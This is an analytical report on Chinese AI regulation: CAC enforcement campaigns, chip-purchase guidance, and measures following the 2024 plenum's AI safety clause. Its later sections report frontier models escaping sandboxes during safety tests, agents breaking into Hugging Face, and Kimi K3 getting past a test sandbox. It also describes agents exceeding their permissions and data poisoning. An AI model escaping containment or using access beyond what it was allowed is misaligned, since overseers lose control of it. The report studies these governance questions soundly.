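The opinion's own contribution was to give every province the same orders at the same time, which showed investors that no friendly local government would be able to help. Without it, an education bureau in one city might have tightened its licensing while the next city welcomed the companies that left. The opinion was less effective against tutors who worked without a company. Many parents continued to pay for lessons in private homes, some of them with teachers posing as housekeepers.

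AI companies have little reason to expect the treatment that private tutoring firms received, because the leadership thought tutoring was harmful in itself, while it considers AI a strategic industry. The tutoring case is evidence of how quickly officials and firms will act on clear prohibitions, but the AI safety clause contains none.

### Nvidia's chips, 2025

The American company Nvidia makes the chips that most large AI models run on. US export controls prevented it from selling its best chips to China, so it designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, including the H20 and later the RTX Pro 6000D. In 2025 several news organisations reported that Chinese officials were telling technology companies not to buy them.

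Some of what happened is on the public record:

- On 31 July the CAC announced that it had summoned Nvidia over "backdoor" security risks in the H20, shortly after the US government had said it would allow sales again. The CAC asked for an explanation and supporting documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.
- On 15 September the market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's anti-monopoly law in connection with an acquisition.
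- Nvidia reported about US$50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in late October. In August it had said that it could ship between US$2 billion and US$5 billion of them in that quarter if geopolitical problems eased.

Reports of the instructions to buyers rely on unnamed sources. In August Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Reuters reported that officials had asked Tencent, ByteDance and others why they needed it when Chinese chips were available. On 17 September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. In November Reuters reported guidance that new data centres with any state funding must use only Chinese chips. Under that guidance, projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips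 or cancel plans to buy them.

No government body published any of this guidance. It is unclear whether the instructions to the technology companies were in writing, or whether the CAC gave them as a Party body or a state body. Officials probably did discourage purchases, since several news organisations with different sources reported broadly the same thing and Nvidia's sales were very low. The wording is much less certain, and "avoid", "justify" and "stop" would be quite different instructions.

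Firms also had their own reasons to buy less. Reuters reported just before the September instruction that large companies had shown little interest in the RTX Pro 6000D because it was expensive for what it did. Nvidia's finance chief blamed the missing H20 orders on both geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Washington had also not settled the terms on which it would let Nvidia sell. The drop in sales therefore cannot measure how far companies obeyed Beijing.

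In November the Financial Times reported, again from unnamed sources, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres that used Nvidia's chips. If this is right, the companies still wanted the chips and were willing to use them where the CAC was not looking as closely. They followed the instruction on purchases for China without adopting the policy of self-reliance behind it.

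The companies that the CAC reportedly called can hardly have been obeying a document, because there was none they could show to a lawyer. The CAC did not need one, because the companies depend on it for chatbot filings, app decisions and cybersecurity reviews, and they had seen what it did to DiDi. In state-funded data centres, officials could simply withdraw funding from developers that kept their foreign chips.

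The CAC could use the same powers for AI safety. The founder of the Hangzhou chatbot company would probably send the monthly risk report her local office asked for, because she has to file her next model there. She would have much less reason to spend money looking for risks the office has not asked about.

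## What does a campaign against AI misuse do?

About once a year, the CAC tells all its local offices to ask companies about the same AI problems at the same time. These campaigns are bursts of enforcement, each against a named problem, ordered from the centre and limited in time. The official term is 专项行动 ("special action"). Scholars often call the method 运动式执法 ("campaign-style enforcement"), rarely as praise. The Politburo also used "campaign-style" critically in July 2021, when it told officials to correct that approach to carbon reduction.

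### Why use campaigns?

China has far more rules than its inspectors can enforce. Suppose a city office can inspect 100 of its 5,000 companies a year. Each company can expect a visit once in fifty years, so a manager might reasonably ignore a rule that is expensive to follow. If the office drops its other inspections for a three-month campaign and checks only whether companies have completed the required filing for their chatbots, it might reach every company in the city that runs one. A chatbot company that breaks the rule will then probably be caught, even though the office has no new staff and the law hasn't changed.

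Campaigns also help Beijing supervise its officials. The CAC cannot see what 31 provincial offices do day to day, but after a campaign it can compare their reports on the same problems over the same weeks. An office with nothing to report will have to explain why.

AI regulation has the same mismatch between rules and inspectors. In the first seven weeks of its 2025 campaign, the CAC dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, over ten times the number of services it had accepted for filing by the end of 2024. Most of these products probably came from small operators unknown to the agency.

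### The 2025 campaign

The CAC runs a yearly series of campaigns called Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright"). In February 2025 it announced that AI misuse would be a central focus that year (China Daily, 2025), which gave companies about two months' warning. The campaign on the abuse of AI technology (清朗·整治AI技术滥用) began on 30 April and was to last three months. The CAC issued the notice under its Party name, according to China Daily's *China launches special crackdown on abuse of AI technology* (2025).

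China IP Law Update's *China Launches Special Campaign* (2025) translates the list of problems. The first phase was about AI tools and the companies behind them, and covered six:

- products that had skipped the filing, or that undressed people in photographs or cloned faces and voices without consent
- tutorials and sales of such tools
- poor control of training data, including data that infringed copyright or privacy
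- weak security, such as content review too small for the size of the business
- missing labels on AI-generated content
- filed products that gave advice in medicine, finance or services for minors without special safeguards, leading to problems such as "AI prescribing"

The second phase focused on how people used AI tools. It targeted seven problems: rumours, false information, pornographic and vulgar content, impersonation, fake accounts run in bulk by paid posters, non-compliant AI apps, and harm to minors. The detailed descriptions are very broad and include AI fortune-telling, improper "resurrection" of the dead, and "malicious interpretations" of major policies. The last of these could cover much ordinary political criticism.

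Local offices carried out most of the campaign by giving orders to platforms. Shanghai's office told the social media companies Xiaohongshu and Bilibili and the retailer PDD to remove content and unauthorised AI products, according to TechNode (2025). Xiaohongshu and Bilibili also opened channels for users to report harmful AI content. Local offices elsewhere cut off the marketing channels of non-compliant products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results*.

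### What the figures leave out

On 20 June 2025 the CAC published results for the first phase. Besides the 3,500 products, it counted more than 960,000 items of illegal or harmful content and over 3,700 accounts, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025).

These totals are hard to reconcile with Shanghai's. About a week earlier, Shanghai had reported more than 820,000 posts, 1,400 accounts and about 2,700 AI agents. If both sets of figures count the same things, one city was responsible for about 85 per cent of the removals and more than three-quarters of the products. Several large platforms based in Shanghai delete posts by users all over the country, but Douyin, Kuaishou, Weibo and Baidu are in Beijing and Tencent is in Guangdong, so the rest of China can hardly have removed only 140,000 items. More likely, the offices counted differently,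 or the CAC left out part of what Shanghai reported.

Even a consistent count would be weak evidence of whether the campaign worked. The CAC did not estimate how much illegal AI content was online before or afterwards, so 960,000 items could be most of it or a tiny fraction. The totals also don't show how much the platforms would have deleted in a normal spring.

The CAC gave no total for fines either. A total would help a company decide how much to spend on compliance, because losing an app listing for a week and paying a million yuan are very different risks.

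### What changed in 2026

The next campaign began on 30 April 2026, exactly a year after the first, and was to last four months. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists seven problems for each phase. Filing, training data and labels remained on the first list. The CAC added poor security management of open-source models and data poisoning, which means putting corrupted material into a model's training data to change its answers. It put a new problem, "digital swill", at the top of the second list. The term means low-quality content mass-produced with AI, and the CAC grouped it with AI videos that rewrite Chinese literary classics.

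The table gives the totals that the CAC published for 2026, from Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) and Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), beside those for 2025.

| | 2025, phase one | 2026, phase one | 2026, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | 20 June | 6 July | 2 September |
| AI products, sites or apps | 3,500+ | 14,000+ | 2,400+ |
| Items of content | 960,000+ | 6 million+ | 5.61 million+ |
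| Accounts | 3,700+ | 26,000+ | 49,000+ |
| Also removed | – | 1,300+ listings for AI goods, 9 open-source datasets | – |

The first phase ran about two weeks longer in 2026 than in 2025 before the CAC reported its results. Per day, the CAC dealt with about three times as many products as in 2025 and nearly five times as much content. There may have been more offenders, since AI tools had become much better and cheaper, or the CAC may have looked harder or counted more generously. Without a baseline, we can't tell from the figures which of these explains the increase.

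The 2026 reports give more detail about what local offices did. Zhejiang's office, which covers Hangzhou, advised major platforms individually on compliance under the slogan "one company, one policy". In the first phase it had companies retest their models frequently and improve how accurately the models interpreted users' requests. Guangdong's office combined technical monitoring with site visits and summonses, and Jiangsu's opened a window for complaints about five kinds of violation.

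The reports also name many companies, nearly always to praise them. Huawei added a check on filing and labels to its app store, and Alibaba improved its keyword blocking. The reports hide most of each offender's name, for example "天\*\*小" on Weibo. They also mask the names of non-compliant AI products, which makes these products harder for users to identify and avoid.

Other Chinese bodies do name firms. In May 2025 the National Cybersecurity Information Center listed 35 apps that had collected personal data improperly, including the chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025), a machine-written summary. Fourteen months later the CAC praised Zhipu, which developed Zhipu Qingyan, for its content review.

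The CAC also acted on AI outside the two main campaigns. In February 2026 it announced that it had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a drive against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode (2026). OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports the larger total in its title as of early May. But this too is a machine-written summary and doesn't specify the period it covers, so it is weak evidence of a sevenfold increase.

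### What legal force does a campaign have?

Like a Party document, a campaign notice cannot create a penalty. etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦就AI應用亂象開展四個月整治行動，關注AI數據投毒等問題* (2026) reported that the CAC promised only to punish accounts, content agencies and platforms "according to law". Legally, then, a campaign can only make officials more likely to use powers they already have.

They do have powers over many of the listed problems. The law firm Han Kun (2026) describes a series of AI rules that began with recommendation algorithms in 2022 and covered human-like chatbots by 2026. The 2023 provisions on deep synthesis, the Chinese term for deepfakes and other generated media, are typical. The CAC issued them as an order with the agreement of the industry and public security ministries, so they are a ministerial rule. A company that offers face or voice editing must prompt its users to get the consent of the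 person they are imitating. But the provisions set no fines and refer officials to other laws. To fine a face-swapping app, an office has to find a breach of another law, such as the Personal Information Protection Law.

The Cyberspace Administration of China listed missing labels among the campaign's targets in April 2025, but its detailed labelling measures, in the *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025), did not take effect until 1 September, after the three-month campaign was due to end. Until then officials could rely only on the more general labelling duties in earlier rules. According to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025), the authorities used the first phase to speed up implementation of the labelling rules. That probably meant pressing platforms to comply before the measures became binding.

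The CAC's report of September 2026 gives a better idea of how much punishment rests on law. In the first six of its seven groups of typical cases, accounts on platforms such as Weibo, Douyin and Xiaohongshu were dealt with 依法依约, "according to law and agreement". The agreement is the contract between the platform and its user. If Douyin closes an account for breaking its terms of service, no government agency has imposed a penalty, so the user cannot challenge one in court. The user could sue Douyin over the contract, though few people would do that over a video.

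The CAC mentioned warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure only for the seventh group, AI products whose agents produced pornographic material. It reserved these penalties for operators who refused to correct the problem.

The totals also mix content that breaks the law with content that is merely unwelcome. A fake video of a film star selling face cream is probably illegal in several ways. It is much harder to say which statute an absurd AI version of the sixteenth-century novel *Journey to the West* breaks, yet the CAC's first group of cases included such videos. China's rules on online content distinguish illegal information, which platforms must remove, from "undesirable" information (不良信息), which they should guard against. In the second phase the CAC had platforms remove both kinds and reported a single total of 5.61 million items that "violated laws and rules".

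Platforms have good reason to remove too much. They can be fined for leaving illegal content up, and more heavily since January 2026, but they lose almost nothing by deleting a harmless video by mistake. The incentive to over-remove is even stronger during a campaign, when the local office is asking for numbers. Some of the 5.61 million items were therefore probably lawful. The CAC publishes no figures on appeals or restored posts, so outsiders can't estimate how many.

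### Do the effects last?

This is easier to measure for air pollution than for online content, because instruments record pollution before, during and after a campaign. In *The Promise of Beijing* (2013), Yuyu Chen, Ginger Zhe Jin and two colleagues studied the clean-up for the 2008 Olympics by comparing Beijing's official air pollution index with those of other Chinese cities from 2000 to 2009. They also checked the index against NASA satellite measurements of particles in the air, because officials had a motive to make the reported figures look better.

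About 60 per cent of the improvement had disappeared by the end of October 2009, a little over a year after the Games. Most of the improvement had come from closing plants and restricting traffic. In the summer of 2008, cars could drive only on alternate days, depending on their number plates, but this rule ended in September. The Olympic clean-up was much larger than an ordinary enforcement drive, so the effect of an ordinary drive might fade faster.

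Shi Qingling, Guo Feng and Chen Shiyi (2016) studied daily air quality in Chinese cities around the annual meetings of local legislatures and advisory bodies, when local leaders particularly want clear skies. The air improved during the meetings, which they called "political blue sky", and was worse than usual afterwards, which they called "retaliatory pollution". Factories were presumably making up for lost production. Beijing does not order these clean-ups, so they are not strictly campaigns, but they involve a similar short burst of pressure.

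Deepfakes should return after a campaign more easily than steel output does, because an impersonator who loses an account can open another and AI makes the next video in minutes. The CAC targeted impersonation in 2025 and again in 2026. At the end of September 2026, weeks after the second campaign's results, it began a two-month campaign on false personas in short videos, which included AI impersonation. In early November it reported acting against another 47,000 items and 3,961 accounts in a drive against AI fakes of public figures, according to ITHome's *网信部门整治 AI 假冒公众人物* (2026). This pattern would fit either a rebound or steady growth in deepfakes, and the CAC publishes nothing for the months between campaigns that would help to tell which it is.

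### What campaigns do well

Campaigns are faster than legislation. A notice made data poisoning a national enforcement priority in April 2026, while a general AI law was still at the research stage that August. Campaigns can also get agencies that normally work separately to deal with the same problem. According to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation*, which cites Reuters, the CAC coordinated the 2026 campaign with the Ministry of Public Security and other agencies. This helps against fraud, because the CAC can have an account closed but only the police can arrest the person behind it.

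Some of the results may also outlast the campaign. Once Huawei checks the filing of every AI app before listing it, an unfiled chatbot has trouble reaching Huawei's users even without inspections. Jiangsu's complaints window could also have a lasting effect if somebody keeps reading the complaints. The CAC seems to want more lasting controls, since after the first phase in 2025 it planned to build a technical monitoring system and standardise its sanctions. The Olympic study supports this approach, because the gains lasted only as long as the measures did.

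The harm falls mostly on people who don't appear in the reports, such as a user whose lawful video was removed or a data leak victim whose complaint went unread while the office looked for AI content. Companies can also learn the timetable. Two campaigns began on 30 April, so a careless developer might fix its products in March and let its standards slip in September.

### Would a campaign work on frontier models?

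Safety researchers' biggest worries about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, include that one could help someone make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control. The 2026 campaign dealt with such risks only marginally. The CAC reported that the developer MiniMax was blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its models, and that DeepSeek screened its training data for samples that could secretly manipulate a model. These are real safety measures, but the CAC didn't mention when the companies had introduced them or how well they worked, so the campaign may not deserve the credit.

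Campaign methods are otherwise a poor fit for dangerous capabilities. Anyone can see a face-swapped video, but skilled testers may need weeks to uncover a dangerous capability. Removal is also difficult. A company can withdraw a chatbot, but many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and cannot recall downloaded copies. Security management of open-source models was on the 2026 list, but the CAC's results mention nine datasets and no withdrawn models.

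Counting results would make matters worse, because it would lead ambitious officials to choose videos over testing models. A local office that spent four months testing one model thoroughly could report only that model, while its neighbour reported half a million videos.

Regulators usually run campaigns because they have too few inspectors for too many offenders, but that reason hardly applies to frontier models either. Probably only a few dozen Chinese companies train large models from scratch, and regulators could visit all of them every year. Regulators lack people who can test the models, and a four-month campaign is too short to train testers. A campaign also doesn't cover models that companies train after it ends.

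A campaign could still help collect information. The CAC could order every developer, in every province and by the same date, to hand over the results of any safety tests it has run on its most capable model. It already has some legal basis for this with services offered to the public, because the 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give technical help. Those measures would not cover a model that a developer kept for its own engineers, so a developer could keep its strongest model internal and submit tests for a weaker one.

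## What followed the 2024 call for AI safety oversight?

In July 2024 a Central Committee plenum called for a lasting system for overseeing AI safety, which officials should complete by 2029. Since then Chinese authorities have issued an emergency plan and several sets of guidance, set up a safety association, and begun work on a binding standard. Some of this would probably have happened without the plenum, because AI was improving quickly, other governments were founding AI safety institutes, and the CAC had been regulating algorithms for years.

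Dates and citations roughly indicate how much the clause caused. Chinese officials usually cite the higher-level document they are carrying out, so a measure that doesn't cite the Decision probably came from somewhere else. The clause may have sped up projects that began before July 2024, but it did not cause them. The table also records whether each measure gives anyone new power over AI developers, because an oversight system without such power would be of little use.

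| Measure | Issuer and legal rank | Names the Decision or Xi's April 2025 study session? | Under way before July 2024? | New power over developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan, February 2025 | Central Committee and State Council; joint document | No, and it came before the session | Probably | No |
| China AI Safety and Development Association, February 2025 | Research institutions; no legal rank | No | Yes, as an idea | No |
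| Emergency-response guide, draft December 2024, final September 2025 | TC260; voluntary | The draft came before the session; no known link to the Decision | Its main ingredients existed | No |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | CAC, planning commission and industry ministry; normative document | The session, but only in the CAC's press briefing | No | Not by itself |
| Mandatory standard on agents, drafting approved July 2026 | Standards administration, with the CAC in charge; binding once issued | Not in the published account | No sign of it | Yes, once in force |
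| Warning about models leaving test environments, September 2026 | CAC official; remark at a press conference | Not in the published account | No | No |

The most direct response to the clause was a *People's Daily* article by a senior official from Jiangsu province. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that he discussed the clause and called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. The official explainer to the Decision had instead mentioned risks to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. Officials could therefore find at least two quite different interpretations of the clause within months.

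### The emergency plan

On 25 February 2025 the Central Committee and the State Council published a new national plan for emergencies of every kind. Peking University's urban governance institute pointed out that the new plan replaced one almost twenty years old, and that the leadership had given it a high rank by issuing it as a joint document.

Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed the text, which mentions AI safety once. Paragraph 3.2.1 tells regions and departments to monitor a long list of areas for early signs of an emergency and to propose warnings. The list includes the weather, earthquakes, deserts, plant diseases, food and drugs, unusual financial movements and network data, and ends with "AI safety" (人工智能安全).

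*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites this list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes on the scale of a natural disaster. The list is weak evidence for that, since it also includes deserts and plant diseases alongside earthquakes. Paragraph 1.3, which defines the emergencies the plan covers, is more informative. It sets out four classes, none of which mentions AI: natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to social order. Cybersecurity and data incidents count as accidents, along with factory explosions and nuclear accidents.

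Because of this omission, nobody coordinates the response to AI incidents as the CAC does for cyber and data incidents. Local leaders answer for emergency work, and superiors can punish those who fail to write the required plans or hold regular drills. But AI is not on the list of emergencies to rehearse for, so it would be hard to fault a mayor who has never held an AI drill.

The drafters had probably read the AI clause, because their opening paragraph repeats, word for word, another instruction from the same item of the Decision, item 51. That instruction is about emergency command (大安全大应急框架下应急指挥机制), not AI. A new plan was also likely even without the clause, because the legislature had revised the Emergency Response Law on 28 June 2024, less than three weeks before the plenum met. The clause may explain the six characters about AI in the monitoring list, but it probably explains little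 else.

### The Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association made its debut in the same month, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in 2023. She said it had government support. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry.

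When Singer and colleagues studied the Association a few months later, they found no dedicated staff, research team or budget. Its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. The British institute had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, and it tested AI models, which the Association did not. The Association's main job was to represent China abroad. Other governments had initially left China out of their network of institutes, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the Association as a way to claim a seat.

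The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute is slightly older than the plenum. In June 2024 several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the suggestion, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". After the plenum in July, some people took the clause on AI safety oversight as a sign that the leadership might make frontier AI safety a priority. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the official institute. So the clause probably helped a group of experts get backing for something they already wanted. Their launch document proposes six kinds of international cooperation, but mentions neither the Decision nor an oversight system for China.

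Within China, the Association has worked mainly through pledges. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised an industry alliance that they would assess their models for safety before release. The companies updated these commitments in July 2025 at a session that the Association convened in Shanghai, and five more companies signed. The updated commitments include assessing the risk that people will abuse AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

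Some of the Association's members do test models. In November 2025 one of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen. It judged two to be high risk, partly because of how often they could help a non-professional produce complete attack code. As a research institute, the academy can publish such a finding but cannot order a company to withdraw the model.

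### TC260's emergency guide

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI services in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025. It is a practice guide, which ranks below even a recommended national standard, so no company has to follow it.

TC260 sorted incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The categories come from a 2023 national standard and include cyberattacks that use AI, tampering with a model, and hidden backdoors. The advice follows the four phases of the Emergency Response Law:

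1. **Prevention and preparedness.** The company invests in emergency preparation before anything has gone wrong.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** It watches what users type and what the model answers, if possible automatically and in real time.
3. **Response and rescue.** It acts quickly to deal with an incident.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction.** It reviews how well it responded.

In December 2024, TC260 published a draft guide covering monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi asked the Politburo for all three in April 2025, so the draft cannot have been a response to his request, though his words may have helped it progress. The plenum clause came five months before the draft and could have prompted it. But TC260 based the guide on an existing standard and an existing law, and other people were asking for the same thing. In September 2024, an international group of AI experts,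 including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, signed a statement urging governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness".

### The policy on AI agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the planning agency) and the industry ministry issued "implementation opinions" on AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) argues that Chinese regulators had not previously treated agents as a separate subject of governance. The policy is a normative document, so it cannot create licences or penalties.

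In the preamble, the three agencies name only one parent document, the State Council's August 2025 opinions on "AI+", the programme for spreading AI through the economy. Safety comes up in the press briefing, published as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). An official there explains the background by quoting Xi's request to the Politburo and then turns to "AI+", without mentioning the Third Plenum. On paper, the agent policy therefore derives from a growth programme that the government announced in March 2024, four months before the plenum's safety clause.

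It still contains the most specific official language so far on agents that get out of control. The agencies list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times. The CAC's official mentioned "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控) together with privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. Here the phrase probably means an agent that deletes the wrong files or spends money without permission. That is a much smaller worry than the one in TC260's 2024 framework, that a future AI could compete with humans for control.

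The main safeguard divides an agent's decisions into three tiers, which China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* summarises from a report by the Chinese business magazine *Caixin*. Some decisions belong only to the user, some need the user's authorisation, and the agent can make the rest alone. An email assistant, for example, might sort messages by itself, ask before sending a reply, and never be able to transfer money. Even in the third tier, users have the right to know what the agent has decided and keep the final say. Presumably they can overrule the agent afterwards, since a decision they had to approve first would not be autonomous.

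The guidelines may bind developers less than press reports suggest. The Straits Times wrote that they "require" developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. In Sinocism's bilingual version, a sentence with this content appears under research on software tools, in the part on "consolidating the foundation for development". The Chinese sentence has no subject, so officials could carry it out by funding a university laboratory, without asking anything of developers.

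Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners quoted by China Policy, thinks the policy is aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned firms and large platforms, and gives them rules for pilots, testing, rollout and building infrastructure. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes stricter measures, with mandatory standards, filings and product recalls for sectors such as healthcare and public safety, and self-regulation for low-risk ones. Both accounts can be right if the agencies were announcing their intentions. They would still need a law, a rule or a mandatory standard to make a hospital supplier recall an agent.

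A month earlier, regulators had taken a stronger measure on chatbots that imitate people. According to the People's Government of Hunan Province, the CAC and four other departments issued regulations requiring security assessments and algorithm filings for these services. They also proposed a "sandbox" platform, an isolated space for testing AI safely. Companies must comply with the regulations even if no official contacts them.

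### A binding standard for agents

Two documents on agent safety followed in July 2026. On 1 July TC260 released another voluntary practice guide, on deploying and using agents securely. According to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, it covers agents from assessment before use to retirement, and is meant to be in line with the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws.

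Later that month the Standardization Administration of China approved the drafting of a mandatory national standard, "Basic Requirements for the Safety of Agent Applications" (智能体应用安全基本要求). The Q in its plan number, 20263116-Q-252, marks it as mandatory. The CAC is in charge of the standard, and the lead drafters are the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency response centre.

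This measure could bind AI companies more tightly than any other since the plenum, because China's Standardization Law bars anyone from selling or providing a product or service that does not meet a mandatory standard. The drafters are supposed to turn general safety "red lines" into requirements that laboratories can test, covering dangers such as leaked information, misused tools, and agents that exceed their permissions or depart from the user's intent. Regulators could then use the results to decide which agents may enter the market.

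The standard will cover agents that companies offer to the public, but not those a developer runs internally. It also will not take effect soon, because drafters of mandatory standards normally have up to 24 months to submit a text for approval, in this case until the middle of 2028, and companies usually then get time to adapt.

The published account, which first appeared in a telecoms industry newspaper, does not mention the Third Plenum. It attributes the project to China Mobile's technical work and earlier research in several standards bodies, and presents it partly as a way for China to shape international rules on agents. The project also came less than three months after the agent policy, which supported mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, so that policy is a more likely immediate cause than the Third Plenum clause from two years before.

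The industry ministry is writing its own standards. Sina reported that by October 2026 the ministry had consulted the public on planned industry standards for AI safety governance, agent interfaces, and the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools and data. It is unclear how the ministry will divide this work with the CAC.

### The warning of 1 September 2026

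On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, told a press conference that incidents at several technology giants had shown the risk of advanced models getting out of control. According to Global Times, which names no company, some frontier models had bypassed their sandboxes during safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems outside. In July, agents that had escaped OpenAI's control broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The Straits Times reports that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got past a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

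Wang's press remark is not binding, but it is useful because it describes a danger that the other measures mostly miss. These models escaped during testing. A standard for public-facing agents would not cover a developer's test environment, and the 2023 measures on generative AI do not cover it either.

The last of the five challenges Wang listed was "technological hegemony". Wang said this included export controls and "misleading test reports" that some countries use to try to discredit others' AI. A Chinese official who believes this will be reluctant to act against a domestic developer on the basis of a foreign test, even if, as with Kimi K3, the test found the problem Wang was warning about.

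### The AI law

A comprehensive AI law would be the most obvious way to create an oversight system, but China has arguably moved further from passing one since the July 2024 plenum. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, both published before the plenum, listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to submit to the legislature. Its 2025 plan dropped the draft law and promised only to advance legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI.

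According to China Policy, the State Council showed slightly more urgency in its 2026 plan, calling for faster progress on this legislation and on rules for common elements such as data, computing power, algorithms and cybersecurity. It named no bill or date, and neither did the Foreign Ministry official who said in August that research on a broader law was accelerating. The change since 2024 may be smaller than it looks, because the government never published a draft, and including the law in earlier plans did not prove that a draft was finished.

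Regulators still write separate rules for separate technologies. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI, labelling, ethics and human-like chatbots. Wang Xinrui expects more of this "small-incision" legislation, or short laws on particular risks, because AI products change so fast. The only statutory change on AI safety since the plenum, the new article in the Cybersecurity Law, makes the state responsible for monitoring and gives developers no new duties.

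The legislature could move faster if the leadership wanted it to. Its five-year plan leaves room for extra projects connected with reform, according to NPC Observer. After the plenum, the legislature's legal chief described a step-by-step method in which it first adopts a short decision and passes the full law later. It had done this only for Hong Kong, most famously with the national security law of 2020. For AI, a decision of a few articles could name a regulator and give it the power to inspect models, leaving the details for later.

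### What the 2029 deadline covers

Nobody yet has a clear mandate to examine the most capable Chinese models for dangerous abilities before their developers use or release them. Zhang and colleagues, four of whom work at Chinese universities, want regulators to require such tests. They also want developers to state in advance which abilities would trigger which safeguards. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, and to report incidents within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The closest equivalent in China is the companies' voluntary pledges.

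In spring 2025 an anonymous author wrote in ChinaTalk that the plenum clause had "yet to bear any substantive fruit". The agent standard may change that, but the published documents behind it trace back to "AI+", not to the Decision. The best reason to think the clause has had more influence is that many of the relevant documents may be unpublished, as the Party's 2017 cybersecurity measures were at first. A CAC official's work plan may well include the line "AI safety oversight system, 2029".

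The 2029 deadline is flexible. For the seven laws the Central Committee named in the Decision, NPC Observer thinks it may be enough for the legislature to have begun deliberating by then. Officials have even more room with the AI clause, which doesn't name a law, a regulator or a minimum set of powers. If the agent standard takes effect in time, the CAC could present it, together with the chatbot filings it has run since 2023, as the oversight system the Central Committee asked for, although that system wouldn't cover a developer's unreleased models.

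## When does a safety instruction lose to a growth target?

Chinese officials cannot carry out every instruction, so they tend to act on those their superiors measure and reward. Political scientists call this selective implementation. The AI safety clause could therefore have no effect even if no official opposes it.

### Which instructions officials carry out

In *Selective Policy Implementation in Rural China* (1999), Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li asked why many rural officials enforced policies that villagers hated, such as birth limits and fee collection, but ignored central policies that villagers liked, such as fair village elections and caps on those fees. Officials who were lazy or beyond Beijing's control would have neglected birth limits too, since enforcing them was among the most unpleasant parts of the job.

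O'Brien and Li argued that officials had come to depend on their immediate superiors, who judged them on measurable results. A township could count births and receipts, but it could not easily score the fairness of an election. Villagers knew when an official broke the rules, but they had few ways to punish him after the Mao-era mass campaigns ended.

Maria Edin's *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (2003) is more favorable to Beijing, arguing that selective implementation shows how well the Party can control local officials on the few policies it treats as priorities. The two accounts are compatible, and both imply that AI safety will get attention if it becomes one of those priorities.

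Later researchers tested the idea on water pollution, which instruments can measure. In the mid-2000s Beijing made cuts in chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of organic pollution, count towards local leaders' promotion. In *Water Pollution Progress at Borders*, Matthew Kahn, Pei Li and Daxuan Zhao (2015) studied rivers at provincial boundaries, where leaders have little reason to cut pollution because it flows on to their neighbours. Chemical oxygen demand fell there, but heavy metal pollution, for which Beijing had set no such target, did not.

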